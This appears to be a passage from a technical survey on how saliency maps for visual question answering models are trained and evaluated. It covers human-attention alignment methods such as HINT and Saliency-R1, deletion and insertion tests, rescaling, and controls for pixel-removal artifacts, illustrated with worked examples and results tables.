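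### Training a model to match people

Training a model to bring its map closer to the human one might still make it more reliable. Researchers usually test this on VQA-CP, which rearranges the second VQA dataset so that the common answers differ between training and test questions. For example, the most common answer to questions about sports might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a model that guesses from the question's wording does badly.

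Selvaraju and colleagues started from UpDn, a model that receives one vector for each object that a detector has found in the photograph. Their method, HINT, first gives each object box $k$ a human score

$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}},$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the average values of the human map inside and outside the box. If the average is 0.6 on the hydrant and 0.2 elsewhere, the hydrant scores 0.75. The model's own score for each box is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the box's vector, summed over the vector's elements. Whenever two boxes are in a different order for the model than for people, HINT adds the difference between their gradients to the training loss. With a gradient of 0.3 for the hydrant and 0.5 for the pavement, the penalty is 0.2. The ordinary loss for wrong answers stays in place.

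Training with HINT on human maps for about 6% of the data raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73%. Applying the same penalty to attention weights instead of gradients gave 39.37%, which is no gain. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the later layers can ignore what the attention selects, and they take HINT's success as a sign that the model now uses the regions people marked. But the correlation between the model's maps and human maps on the test questions rose only from 0.007 to 0.06, a very small change to account for a gain of seven points in accuracy.

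Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, addressed a related problem, in which a model relies on the right region but gives the wrong answer. Asked what a man was eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, even though the region that most influenced it was the banana in the picture. The correct answer, "banana", depended on the same region, so a map for "banana" would have looked correct despite the wrong answer. Their method therefore penalises the model in two cases. The first is when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant object than to the most influential important one. The second is when a wrong answer ranks above the correct one and is more sensitive than the correct one to that important object.

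Accuracy on VQA-CP was 49.17% with regions from VQA-HAT and 49.45% with regions taken from people's written explanations. The share of test questions where a wrong answer was overly sensitive to the key object fell from 35.5% to about 20% with either source. When the method instead picked objects named in the question or answer, without any human explanation, accuracy was 48.47%. Those objects included just over half of the ones people had marked, so half the human information may be enough, or the gain may have little to do with human information.

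### The same gains from the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, separated these explanations by training both methods on bad regions. In one condition, they replaced each human score $s$ with $1-s$, so that the hydrant's 0.75 became 0.25 and the irrelevant objects came out on top. In another, the scores were random but fixed, and in a third, they were random and changed at every pass through the training data. The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP, averaged over five runs:

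| Regions used in training | HINT, test | HINT, training | Self-Critical Reasoning, test | Self-Critical Reasoning, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 73.9% | 49.1% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 71.2% | 49.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 72.0% | 49.1% | 70.0% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 71.9% | 49.2% | 69.6% |

Plain UpDn scored 40.1% on the test questions and 84.0% on the training questions. The choice of region made no difference to the gain of eight or nine points. Significance tests between the versions of each method gave no p-value below 0.3. These p-values alone would not prove the versions equal, but their scores differ by at most 0.2 points.

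The drop in training accuracy suggests that the penalties disrupted what the model had learned, including its language prior. Losing that prior is an advantage on VQA-CP. The results by question type fit this account. "No" is more common than "yes" in training but less common in the test set, and HINT's score on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human regions and to 67.2% with irrelevant ones. On questions whose answer is neither yes, no nor a number, its score stayed close to UpDn's 47.2%.

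Shrestha and colleagues then tried a method that uses no regions. They added a loss that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero, and applied it to just 1% of the training data. The model reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP. On the ordinary second version of the dataset, where the prior is still useful, all of these methods scored below plain UpDn when the researchers trained them only on the questions with human regions. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain there, but they trained on the full dataset.

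Training HINT on human regions brought its maps somewhat closer to human maps, with a correlation of 0.102, compared with 0.011 for plain UpDn and between 0.051 and 0.057 for HINT trained on random regions. But for 70% of HINT's correct answers, the most influential region was not among the three that people had marked as most relevant. For Self-Critical Reasoning, this was true of 80%, and the version trained on irrelevant regions matched people better than the one trained on relevant regions. Higher accuracy after this kind of training is therefore not evidence that the model has begun to use the right regions.

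Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that these experiments did not test the methods fairly. Human maps mark places in a photograph, but UpDn receives only the objects that a detector has found, and the detector makes mistakes. If the detector has labeled a cow as a rock, training the model to rely on that object teaches it to answer "cow" when given a rock. On GQA, a dataset that lists the objects relevant to each question, only 30% of the training questions came with all the information needed to answer them. The usual method of matching objects by location also marked an average of 5.4 objects as relevant, when only 2.6 had the right content.

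They corrected the missing and misidentified objects in the training data and tested on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. On such questions with changed answer frequencies, these were the accuracies:

| Training method | Uncorrected training data | Corrected training data |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment with human regions | 55.92% | 62.54% |
| Aligned attention weights | 55.25% | 66.17% |
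| HINT | 54.83% | 64.17% |
| Self-Critical Reasoning | 56.13% | 64.34% |

With uncorrected data, alignment had almost no effect or made results worse. With corrected data, it added between 1.6 and 3.6 points, and VisFIS, which also trains on altered inputs, added 6.3. The gains were smaller when Reich and Schultz kept the corrected objects but selected them by location alone. This is better evidence that the regions matter, because more accurate regions helped more. Answering Shrestha and colleagues directly would also require testing random regions under the corrected conditions.

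The result did not hold on VQA-HAT, where relying better on the relevant objects did not consistently improve accuracy. Reich and Schultz suggest that its questions depend more on common sense and that the available object labels are too sparse. So the reply shows that human regions can help a model under good conditions, but a higher VQA-CP score still doesn't establish that a model uses the image better.

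### Rewarding a vision-language model for its map

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, apply this idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available vision-language model, on 8,080 questions with a human-drawn box around the relevant part of each image. The model gets one point for a correct answer, one for following the required format, and up to one more, equal to the share of its map's weight that falls inside the box. A correct response in the right format gets a reward of 2.3 if 30% of the map's weight is in the box, and 2.6 if 60% is. Training samples eight responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

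The map must require little computation because training needs it for every response. It adds up each visual token's direct contributions to a written token's score through the attention layers, and traces these contributions through the reasoning text to the answer.

The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, improved on nine of ten benchmarks. Its score rose from 84.0 to 88.2 on questions about charts and from 86.7 to 88.1 on a test for objects that aren't in the picture, but fell from 82.8 to 81.8 on MMBench, a general benchmark. Much of the improvement came from other parts of the training. According to Gong and colleagues, the saliency reward added an average of 1.5 points on nine of the benchmarks, compared with the same procedure without it.

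The share of the map's weight inside the box rose from 19.26% to 30.08% on held-out questions. The version without the saliency reward, which the paper labels Vision-R1, reached 25.32%, so more than half of the gain occurred without that reward. Twelve volunteers rated the maps for ten examples, and the average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. Both results show that the maps became more plausible, which is close to what the saliency reward trained the model to achieve.

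Gong and colleagues check the faithfulness of their maps with deletion and insertion, which remove the highest-weighted pixels or add them to a blank image and record the model's score. On this scale, 100 is the score with the original image and 0 the score with a blank one. The figures below are for image captions and compare the new map with Grad-CAM and two recent methods:

| Map | Deletion, 5% of pixels | Deletion, 15% | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 5% | Insertion, 15% | Insertion, 30% |
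|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-R1's method | 70.96 | 59.45 | 50.34 | 0.06 | 14.39 | 45.22 |
| AttnLRP | 76.42 | 64.22 | 52.92 | −0.06 | 12.10 | 45.67 |
| TAM | 83.91 | 79.33 | 73.29 | 0.02 | 23.54 | 45.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.19 | 82.44 | 78.34 | −0.10 | 2.47 | 28.02 |

Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores are better for insertion. The new method has the best deletion score here and a competitive insertion score. But these figures are for the smaller Qwen model before the saliency training. They support the choice of map as a training signal, but don't show whether the map is still faithful after the model has been rewarded thousands of times for changing it.

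One reason for doubt is that the map counts only direct contributions through attention and leaves out what the model's other layers add to the score. Suppose an answer's score of 10 consists of 2 points that the map traces to the box, 4 that it traces to the background and 4 that it cannot trace. The box's share of the traced points is 2/6, or 33%. If training changes these to 3, 1 and 6, the share rises to 75%, but the extra untraced points may carry the same information about the background as before. Gong and colleagues cite research that found indirect contributions to be minor, but that research did not study models with a reward for shifting the balance. HINT's experiments with attention weights showed that training can make a map look more human while the answers depend on the same things as before.

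Gong and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment that doesn't use the map. They added noise inside or outside the boxes and measured accuracy. With the lighter noise inside the box, accuracy fell by 16.4 points for the trained model and 10.0 for the original, so the trained model seems to depend more on the relevant region. The results don't support their claim that it also depends less on the background, since the heavier noise outside the box lowered both models' accuracy by 15.4 points.

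After such training, a bright spot inside the box is partly a result of the reward, so it is no longer independent evidence of what the model used. Deletion tests on the trained model, or a map from a method that played no part in the training, could provide some independent evidence. The control from Shrestha and colleagues would also be useful. It would involve training another copy of the model with boxes taken from other photographs and measuring how much of the 1.5-point gain remains.

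## Deletion and insertion tests, where the model must answer

Deletion and insertion tests resemble the uncovering test, but the model answers instead of a person. The experimenter hides or reveals parts of the image in the order of importance given by the map, runs the model on each altered image and records the score of its answer. No person has to recognize a partly visible object, and a map does not score higher just for matching human expectations.

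An older test, pixel-flipping, alters pixels in order of relevance to see how quickly a classifier's output changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave the idea its usual form, with one test that removes pixels and another that adds them.

### From a map to a number

A deletion test has five steps:

1. Run the model on the complete image and record the score of its answer.
2. Rank the pixels by their weight in the map.
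3. Replace the highest-ranked few percent with a neutral filling, such as gray, and record the score of the same answer again.
4. Repeat with the next few percent until the whole image is gone.
5. Plot the score against the share of pixels removed and compute the area $A$ under the curve, with the formula that Lu and colleagues used for people's answers.

In the deletion test, a small area under the curve means that the score fell early, so the map ranked pixels that were necessary for the model's answer near the top. The insertion test starts from a baseline image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. A large area is good in this test because it means that a few pixels were sufficient for the model's answer.

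Petsiuk and colleagues argue that human judgments cannot measure this. If a network recognizes a car by the road under it, a test that compares the map with a box around the car penalizes a map that correctly highlights the road. The same problem arises with the model that answers "cow" when it detects grass. When a deletion test follows a map that highlights the grass, the model's score collapses once the grass is gone, but when the test follows an object detector's map, it removes the cow first and the score doesn't change. The detector's map could do well with human judges and in the uncovering test, but it fails the deletion test.

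Deletion can also test maps for wrong answers, which Rajani had to leave out. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of sheep in which a network also detected a cow, and their map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. One can check this map by removing the black sheep and seeing whether the score for "cow" falls.

Because deletion is cumulative, it also handles duplicated evidence, such as the two cows, better than covering one patch at a time. But the score can't fall until both cows are gone. Suppose a model answers "cow" with a score of 0.9 as long as any grass is visible, and grass covers 60% of the photograph. Even a perfect map then has an area of at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If a model relies on a small sign, its score might drop after only 5% of the pixels are deleted. The area is therefore useful mainly for comparing maps of the same model and image.

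### The same map quality, two very different areas

The language prior affects the area even more directly. In this invented example, a model answers "red" for the hydrant and "yellow" for a banana, in each case with a score of 0.9:

| Share of pixels deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area | Rescaled area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrant, "red" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
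| Banana, "yellow" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

For the hydrant, the area is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.30. The banana's area is two and a half times as large, so its map looks much worse. But the model would answer "yellow" with a score of 0.7 even without a picture, so no ordering of the pixels is likely to push the score much below that.

Rescaling removes this effect. It sets the score with the complete image to 1 and the score with the empty image to 0:

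$$A' = \frac{A - s_{\text{empty}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{empty}}}.$$

This gives (0.30 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.25 for the hydrant and (0.7625 − 0.7)/0.2 = 0.31 for the banana, so the two maps are about equally good at locating the available visual evidence.

The rescaled number hides that the picture contributed 0.8 to the hydrant score and only 0.2 to the banana score, so a careful report would also give those contributions. Rescaling also magnifies noise. If random variation shifts the raw area by 0.02, the rescaled area shifts by 0.025 for the hydrant and 0.1 for the banana. When the full and empty images give the same score, the formula divides by zero, which is appropriate because there is no visual evidence to locate.

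### Order, ties and small steps

The curve depends only on the order in which the map ranks the pixels. A map with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 for two regions gets the same score as one with 0.99 and 0.01. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which tests explanations of text models, argues that this puts dense maps at a disadvantage, because a little noise can swap neighbors in the ranking. The argument is convenient for the paper because it accounts for its own mediocre insertion results, but it is right that these tests ignore how far apart the weights are.

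A sparse map can leave much of the image tied at the lowest value, as when Grad-CAM sets every negative total to zero. If 30% of the pixels have a positive weight, the order of the other 70% is arbitrary, and most of the curve doesn't depend on the map.

One remedy is to look only at the beginning of the curve. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) reports results with 10%, 20% and 30% of the image removed or restored, and Gong and colleagues also stop at 30%. The 2025 paper argues that beyond 30%, the effects of large masks and unnatural images can outweigh the effect of the ranking. People looking at a map also mostly see its brightest part. But a short deletion test may miss duplicated evidence, since the second cow might come later in the ranking.

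### Removing words as well as regions

VQA models take both a question and an image as input, so a complete explanation would cover both. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) presents a method that does this for transformers, the attention-based networks used in current vision-language models. The method scores how relevant each word and image region is to the answer.

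For each attention layer, the method multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that weight. It sets negative products to zero and averages over the layer's parallel sets of weights, called heads:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big].$$

Suppose one head gives the hydrant's body a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.5, and another gives it 0.8 with a gradient of −0.2. The products are 0.3 and −0.16. The negative product is set to zero, so the average is (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15. The second head contributes nothing, despite its larger attention weight, because more attention there would have lowered the score.

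The method then adds up the layers. Its relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity matrix, since each token initially contains only its own information, and every layer updates it with

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R.$$

The product accounts for indirect influence. If the word "hydrant" draws 0.5 from the red body in one layer, and the position that produces the answer draws 0.2 from "hydrant" in the next, the update credits the body with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. VisualBERT processes words and regions in one sequence, so a single matrix is enough. LXMERT processes them in two streams that exchange information, so the method keeps separate matrices for relevance within each stream and between them.

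Chefer and colleagues tested the results on both models with positive and negative perturbation. Positive perturbation removes the most relevant tokens first, so the model's accuracy should drop quickly. Negative perturbation removes the least relevant tokens first, so accuracy should stay intact for as long as possible. *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures* (2026) repeats this procedure for LXMERT on 10,000 questions from the VQA validation data.

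If both use the same filling, negative perturbation and insertion produce the same images in reverse order, so their areas are equal. For example, removing the lowest-ranked 75% of an image gives the same result as adding the highest-ranked 25% to an empty one. The two perturbation tests also allow a comparison with chance, because a random order has the same expected area whichever end it starts from, and the difference between its two areas should be near zero. Suppose negative perturbation of the hydrant photograph gives scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.6 and 0.1. The area is 0.71, against 0.30 for positive perturbation, and the gap of 0.41 measures how much the map's order matters. *AnswerMap* (2026), which runs a deletion test on recent open models, compares with chance directly by also removing a random region that overlaps with none of the maps.

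Removing words from the question can expose a language prior that a map of the image cannot show. If the model still answers "yellow" when every image region is removed, but not when the word "banana" is removed, the answer comes mostly from the question. Removing words and removing image regions are separate tests, though. The 2026 paper on LXMERT infers from its better results on images that its explanations of text are also better, but that inference needs its own test.

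Accuracy is also a crude measure. The probability of "red" can fall from 0.9 to 0.4 without changing the model's answer, which leaves accuracy unchanged. If the model's answer is wrong from the start, accuracy on that question is already zero and cannot fall, however well the map identifies what misled the model. Recording the score of the model's original answer avoids both problems.

### When the answer is a sentence

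A model that writes its answer may word it differently when part of the image is missing, for example "Red" instead of "The hydrant is red". Most tests of such models therefore feed the original answer back to the model with the altered image and compute the new probability of each of its tokens.

This makes the runs comparable, but the fixed words can make later ones predictable. In "It is raining, and the man is holding an umbrella", the final word remains likely even after the umbrella is removed from the image, because the text still mentions rain. A deletion curve for that word measures how much the image contributes beyond what the model has already written.

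Xing and colleagues score only the tokens that pass the selection described earlier, which leaves out words that need no picture. With $I$ for the image, $\tilde{I}$ for its blurred version and $Q$ for the question, the criterion for token $a_t$ is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I, Q) - \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, \tilde{I}, Q).$$

In the reply "The hydrant is red", suppose "hydrant" has a probability of 0.95 with the image and 0.90 without it, because the question already mentions a hydrant. Its log ratio is 0.05. If the probability of "red" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 without the image, its log ratio is 2.2, so only "red" counts under any threshold between the two values.

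In *Seeing It or Not?*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the same ratio, with a noise image instead of the blurred one, to find the words they expect to be based on visual evidence. They want to make models describe fewer objects that aren't in the picture.

Selecting tokens changes the results less than one might expect. With LLaVA-1.5, Xing and colleagues got a deletion score (lower is better) of 0.403 on one dataset when they scored the whole sentence, and 0.366 when they scored only the selected tokens. On another dataset, scoring the whole sentence was slightly better, at 0.286 against 0.292.

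### A method that optimizes its own test

Xing and colleagues compared four kinds of maps on three models. IIA is a gradient-based method for transformers. Each cell gives the rescaled deletion score, where lower is better, followed by the insertion score, where higher is better:

| Model | Questions | Grad-CAM | Chefer and colleagues | IIA | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | MMVP | 0.679 / 0.441 | 0.778 / 0.418 | 0.401 / 0.805 | 0.366 / 0.811 |
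| LLaVA-1.5 | MMStar | 0.689 / 0.372 | 0.869 / 0.283 | 0.333 / 0.870 | 0.292 / 0.953 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CV-Bench | 0.651 / 0.587 | 0.869 / 0.461 | 0.457 / 0.884 | 0.402 / 0.965 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-Bench | 0.685 / 0.379 | 0.808 / 0.378 | 0.371 / 0.824 | 0.358 / 0.864 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | MMVP | 0.341 / 0.501 | 0.528 / 0.589 | 0.576 / 0.551 | 0.305 / 0.778 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | MMStar | 0.406 / 0.550 | 0.575 / 0.620 | 0.621 / 0.578 | 0.317 / 0.870 |
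| LLaVA-OneVision | CV-Bench | 0.443 / 0.562 | 0.594 / 0.630 | 0.660 / 0.553 | 0.295 / 0.924 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-Bench | 0.334 / 0.549 | 0.589 / 0.655 | 0.541 / 0.612 | 0.301 / 0.803 |
| Cambrian | MMVP | 0.416 / 0.513 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.375 / 0.657 |
| Cambrian | MMStar | 0.391 / 0.656 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.334 / 0.860 |
| Cambrian | CV-Bench | 0.471 / 0.599 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.340 / 0.849 |
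| Cambrian | LLaVA-Bench | 0.452 / 0.582 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.372 / 0.786 |

The new method wins everywhere, which is unsurprising given how it makes its maps. It searches for a mask $M$, with values near 0 in the region it will highlight, that minimizes

$$f\big(I \odot M + \tilde{I} \odot (1-M)\big) - f\big(\tilde{I} \odot M + I \odot (1-M)\big) + g(M),$$

where $f$ is the score of the selected tokens and $g$ penalizes masks that are large or ragged. The first term is the score after deleting the highlighted region and the second is the score after inserting only that region. The method thus optimizes very nearly what the test measures, with the same model, image and reply.

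If deletion and insertion measure faithfulness well, optimizing them directly is a sensible way to get a faithful map. But the method's better scores are then a sign that the search worked, not independent evidence that its maps are more faithful than Grad-CAM's. If the tests have weaknesses, a search over masks is likely to exploit them, and the same tests would not reveal this. Xing and colleagues claim too much when they consider the results enough to ensure the method's reliability for their later analyses.

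RISE, the mapping method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the tests, has a milder form of the same advantage. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel the model's average score across the runs in which that pixel stayed visible. RISE therefore makes its map from images similar to those used in the tests, although it does not search for the best test score.

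The comparison between the other methods does not have this problem, but its results are less consistent across models. On LLaVA-1.5, IIA has much better deletion scores than Grad-CAM on all four datasets. On LLaVA-OneVision, Grad-CAM has better deletion scores on all four, while IIA still has slightly better insertion scores on three. A method's rank on one model is therefore weak evidence about its rank on another, so someone who wants to explain a new model has to run the test again.

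Xing and colleagues also use the scores to compare models. With language models of 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, LLaVA-OneVision gets deletion scores of 0.313, 0.305 and 0.304, and the difference between sizes is not significant (p = 0.121). They conclude that the size of the language model hardly changes which parts of an image the system relies on, and their example maps look alike across sizes. The scores alone can't establish this, because two maps that highlight opposite corners of an image can get the same score.

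### The questions that remain after filtering

Before the comparison, Xing and colleagues removed questions whose answers were largely independent of the image. They kept only those for which all three models showed a clear difference in probability with and without the image. This left 35% of MMVP (about 105 questions), 47% of MMStar (about 705) and 34% of CV-Bench (about 900).

The exclusion of the other 53% of MMStar doesn't show that models can answer those questions without seeing the image. One model out of three was enough to exclude a question, and the threshold seems to have been high. Blurring the image lowered the answer's probability by less than 70% for 17.9% of MMStar questions with LLaVA-1.5, 10.4% with LLaVA-OneVision and 9.2% with Cambrian. Even if these were all different questions, they would total only 37.5%, so the filter must have required more than a 70% drop or used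 some other criterion.

A 70% drop also means less when the answer is long, because the probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of ten tokens becomes 11% less likely, the sentence loses 69% of its probability, even though no single token depended much on the image. Xing and colleagues found Cambrian's answers the most sensitive to the image, with drops of more than 70% for about nine in ten questions. If Cambrian writes longer answers than the other models, part of that sensitivity could be due to length.

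The filter makes sense for comparing methods, since a map has little to locate when the answer doesn't depend on the picture. But software produces a map for every question, and viewers don't know whether the question would have passed the filter. The scores in the table cover only the cases where a map had the best chance of being right.

Results on the 100 examples that Xing and colleagues sorted by plausibility and correctness also varied by question type. On questions about the whole scene, all the models tended to answer correctly and highlight plausible regions. On spatial and reasoning questions, they often answered wrongly even when the right region was highlighted. Cambrian did well at counting, though its maps highlighted regions that people wouldn't expect. These patterns are only impressions, because the five question types have only about 20 examples each.

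The same maps also agree poorly with human attention maps. On VQA-HAT, the rank correlation between the two was −0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.195 for LLaVA-OneVision, so the maps with the best deletion scores in this study ranked image regions in an order slightly opposed to the human one. The two evaluations used different questions, and very sparse maps may do badly in a rank correlation, but the results still show that a map can get a good deletion score without agreeing with people.

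### When the model reasons before it answers

Deleting pixels affects everything the model does with the image. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) intervened more selectively on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They left the pixels unchanged and blocked the model's attention to the image tokens, either while it processed the question or from a chosen point in its reply, and measured the resulting loss of accuracy.

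Blocking the image during the reply had no observed effect when the model gave only a final answer, provided it could access the image while processing the question. When the model first reasoned step by step, the same intervention lowered accuracy, but less so if the block started later. In a task about counting colored objects, the loss was small when the block started after 64 tokens. The model could still answer after losing access to the image if text in the context already stated the colors it needed.

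This matters for deletion tests that hold the reply fixed. Suppose a model writes that the picture contains two green stars and a green circle, and then answers "3". If that reasoning is fed back unchanged, the final "3" stays probable even when every pixel is deleted. A deletion curve for the answer token would therefore suggest that the picture was irrelevant, although the model needed it to write the reasoning. A test of such a reply has to include the tokens that describe the image, or let the model write its reasoning again from the altered picture. Osaka and colleagues similarly warn that, when blocking one route causes no loss on their own measure, the information may still be present and used, since it may reach the answer by another route.

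### A perplexity test that hardly moves on VQA

Bousselham and colleagues measure the reference answer's perplexity. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I)\right),$$

so a one-token answer with a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one with a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. They replace between 0% and 90% of the pixels with the dataset's average color, divide the perplexity at each step by its value for the intact image, and compute the area. Because perplexity rises when the model becomes less certain, a large area is good for positive perturbation and a small one for negative, the reverse of the usual reading.

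If removing pixels had no effect, the ratio would stay at 1 and the area would be 0.9. With LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet, where the model names the object in a photograph, positive perturbation gives areas between 1.24 and 2.31 for the eight methods. On 1,000 questions from the second VQA dataset, it gives areas between 0.88 and 0.93. On these questions, removing the pixels that the maps rank highest barely raised the perplexity of the right answer with any method, and with raw attention weights the perplexity fell.

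Short, guessable answers probably account for much of this. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.6 to 0.5 without the picture, its perplexity rises by a factor of only 1.2. If the probability of an unusual bird's name falls from 0.5 to 0.01, its perplexity rises by a factor of 50. The test also scores the reference answer, while the maps explain the words the model chose. If the model answers "blue" and the reference is "red", deleting the evidence for "blue" may make "red" more likely, which would count against a faithful map.

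The gap between positive and negative perturbation is more informative than either number alone, because a random order would have a gap of about zero. These gaps for the VQA questions come from subtracting the areas that Bousselham and colleagues report:

| Map | LLaVA-1.5 | BakLLaVA | PaliGemma | Florence-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | not tested |
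| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| RISE | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| DEX-AR | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

On the first three models, most maps do better than a random order would. DEX-AR, the method the paper introduces, clearly leads only on BakLLaVA. On LLaVA-1.5, the test separates raw attention from the other methods, but the best methods differ very little, and the paper's results table gives no margins of error. On Florence-2, no map does noticeably better than a random order. Further tests in the paper's appendix, including an insertion test, use only ImageNet, so they cannot show that DEX-AR's advantage extends to VQA.

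Under negative perturbation on LLaVA-1.5, seven of the eight methods have areas between 0.77 and 0.80, well below 0.9, so the reference answer oddly became more likely as the low-ranked pixels disappeared. The maps may have given low ranks to pixels that distracted the model. Removing pixels may also have pushed the model towards common answers, which are often correct.

The choice of formula for scaling perplexity also affects the scores. The main text divides the exponential of one perplexity by the exponential of the other, while the appendix divides the perplexities themselves. If perplexity rises from 2 to 4, the first formula gives 7.4 and the second gives 2. An area of 0.9 means no change under both formulas, but the first gives large increases much more weight.

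The appendix lists a separate deletion score, computed by removing the same pixels in the same way. On BakLLaVA and ImageNet, DEX-AR gets 18.10 on the original test and 0.50 on this one, so the two must be scaled differently. DEX-AR comes first on both, but Integrated Gradients drops from second place to fifth.

The two groups also disagree about the method of Chefer and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5. Bousselham and colleagues found that it tied for the best positive perturbation area on VQA, while Xing and colleagues found that it had the worst deletion scores. The studies used different questions, fillings and scores, and unless these are matched, one cannot tell which difference changed the method's rank.

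### How often models answer without the image

Both rescaling and filtering depend on how the model answers without the picture. *MMGist* (2026) measured this for widely used benchmarks by giving models only the text of each question and sampling eight responses. They were right 66.7% of the time on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% of the time on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. The paper attributes this to questions or answer options that leave only one sensible answer, and to facts the language model learned in training. Some of the correct answers are also lucky guesses from a list of options.

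A deletion test on a benchmark like AI2D, then, would include many questions like the one about the banana. Their raw areas would be poor whichever map was used, so an average over the whole benchmark would mostly reflect how guessable its questions are.

The problem depends on the questions, so current models don't always have it. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) controls how its questions are phrased. Without the image, six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, answered only 1.5% to 9.4% of them correctly, depending on the model and the version of the questions. On questions like these, nearly every correct answer requires the image, so raw and rescaled deletion scores would lead to similar conclusions.

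However, accuracy without an image doesn't measure only the language prior. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) gave the same text-only knowledge questions to LLaVA and to Vicuna, the language model inside it. Vicuna answered 53.87% correctly and LLaVA only 39.77%. LLaVA was also more overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.42, compared with 0.20 for Vicuna.

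So a model trained to expect an image may do worse without one than its knowledge of language would allow. In a deletion test, $s_{\text{empty}}$ can then underestimate what the question alone contributes, which makes the image's contribution look too large. A model's guess may also differ between having no image and having a gray or blurred one. Anyone who rescales a curve should therefore take the empty score from the same kind of image that the curve ends with, and treat it as the score for that image, not for having no visual information.

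## How removing pixels can mislead a test, and the controls against it

Almost all the images in a deletion test have holes in them, and few VQA models have trained on such images. When the answer's score falls, the model may have lost its evidence, or the hole may have disrupted how it processes the rest of the picture. Suppose the score for "red" drops from 0.9 to 0.4 when the experimenter deletes the 20% of the image that a map ranks highest. If deleting a random 20% lowers the score to 0.5, most of the drop has little to do with which region the map chose.

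Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be for an image classifier. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of ImageNet's test images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average color, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most of the images, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

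The damage depends on which pixels are removed. Scattered gray dots add sharp edges all over a photograph, while a single gray block leaves most of it intact. One map can therefore get a better deletion score than another because of how its removed pixels are arranged, which makes the comparison unfair.

### How much the filling matters

Xing and colleagues compared three baseline images on LLaVA-1.5. Each cell gives the deletion score, where lower is better, followed by the insertion score, where higher is better:

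| Questions | Blurred image | Blank image | Noise image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.407 / 0.644 | 0.381 / 0.696 |
| MMStar | 0.292 / 0.953 | 0.317 / 0.805 | 0.295 / 0.838 |
| CV-Bench | 0.402 / 0.965 | 0.403 / 0.837 | 0.392 / 0.884 |

Replacing the blurred image with a blank one changes deletion scores little, but it lowers the insertion score on MMVP by 0.167. With the blurred image, the method led IIA by only 0.006 on the same questions. Insertion scores from papers that use different fillings are therefore not comparable.

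The table doesn't show how much the filling affects the test alone. Xing and colleagues' method also uses the baseline image when it searches for a mask, so changing the filling changes the map as well as the test. Making each map once and then testing it with all three fillings would separate the two effects.

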